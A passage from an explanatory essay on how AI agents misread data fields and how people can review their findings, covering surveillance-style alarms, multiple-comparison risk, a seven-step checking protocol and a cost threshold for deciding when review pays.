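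Reviewers also need an accurate idea of how often the agents are wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment didn't test human reviewers.

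### Where the analogy breaks

Disease surveillance is designed to detect change. New York City's alarm, for example, compares the current count *x* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of earlier counts. If an agent misreads the unit in the same way throughout, it multiplies every value by the same factor *k*. The test becomes

$$kx > k\mu + 2k\sigma,$$

and *k* cancels out. A column of weights that averages 180 pounds every month will look like a steady 180 kilograms. The alarm is more useful when a field's meaning changes partway through, as when AI assistants switched from one Google Analytics user count to another.

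A one-off file has no baseline. Levin-Rector and colleagues left out diseases that averaged fewer than four cases a year because the method's statistical assumptions fail for rare events, and an analyst with a single spreadsheet has even less history to compare against. For that analyst, original records, known totals and the data's owner matter more than any statistical alarm. The New York alarm also does not flag decreases, because the department has separate quality checks for those. An agent needs to check for both increases and decreases, since the forum's false finding is a decline.

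The number of findings also differs. At ten minutes each, the 170 alarms in the example would take about 28 hours to review. Daley and colleagues point out that analysts' time once limited how many comparisons anyone tried, whereas an agent can add another in seconds. If an agent runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The agent should therefore report how many comparisons it ran, and the threshold for a positive result should account for that number.

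Having other AI agents do the review may not solve this. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed the reproducibility of research. Human teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%.

### A short protocol

The checks can be combined as follows, although nobody has tested the combination:

1. Before its first query, the agent writes down what a row represents and what each field means, with a source for each statement.
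2. It compares ten random rows, and the rows with the most extreme values, with the original records. If a definition is wrong, it returns to step 1.
3. It computes the answer. A program prints the number of rows used and dropped, and the counts by every available date.
4. The agent lists ways the records alone could have produced the result and tests each one. It also repeats the analysis on a series that shouldn't move and on a total that someone already knows.
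5. It works out the answer under every reading that is still plausible. If they all lead to the same conclusion, it stops and reports that conclusion along with its definitions.
6. If they don't, it asks the data's owner about the choice that changes the answer, then repeats step 5.
7. If the owner doesn't know, the agent reports the answer under each reading, and a person decides whether to act, wait or get better data.

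In the forum case, the agent would probably find its mistake at step 2. If it couldn't open the original messages, it would discover the problem at step 4 by finding that every thread has only one date. It could then count by message date, correct the counts or ask the owner.

A person should decide in advance which findings need the whole protocol, since a manager's passing question may not justify it. Someone also has to decide when people can stop reviewing a certain kind of finding. Lijo suggests a way to work this out. If a misreading takes *κ* minutes to find on average, *R* minutes to fix and *c* minutes to deal with if it gets through, checking pays when the error rate is above

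$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with when missed, the threshold error rate is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, reviewers would need to check 352 findings of that kind and find no errors. They would also need to trace those findings to original records, because a reviewer who trusts the name `date` would accept the forum's false decline every time.
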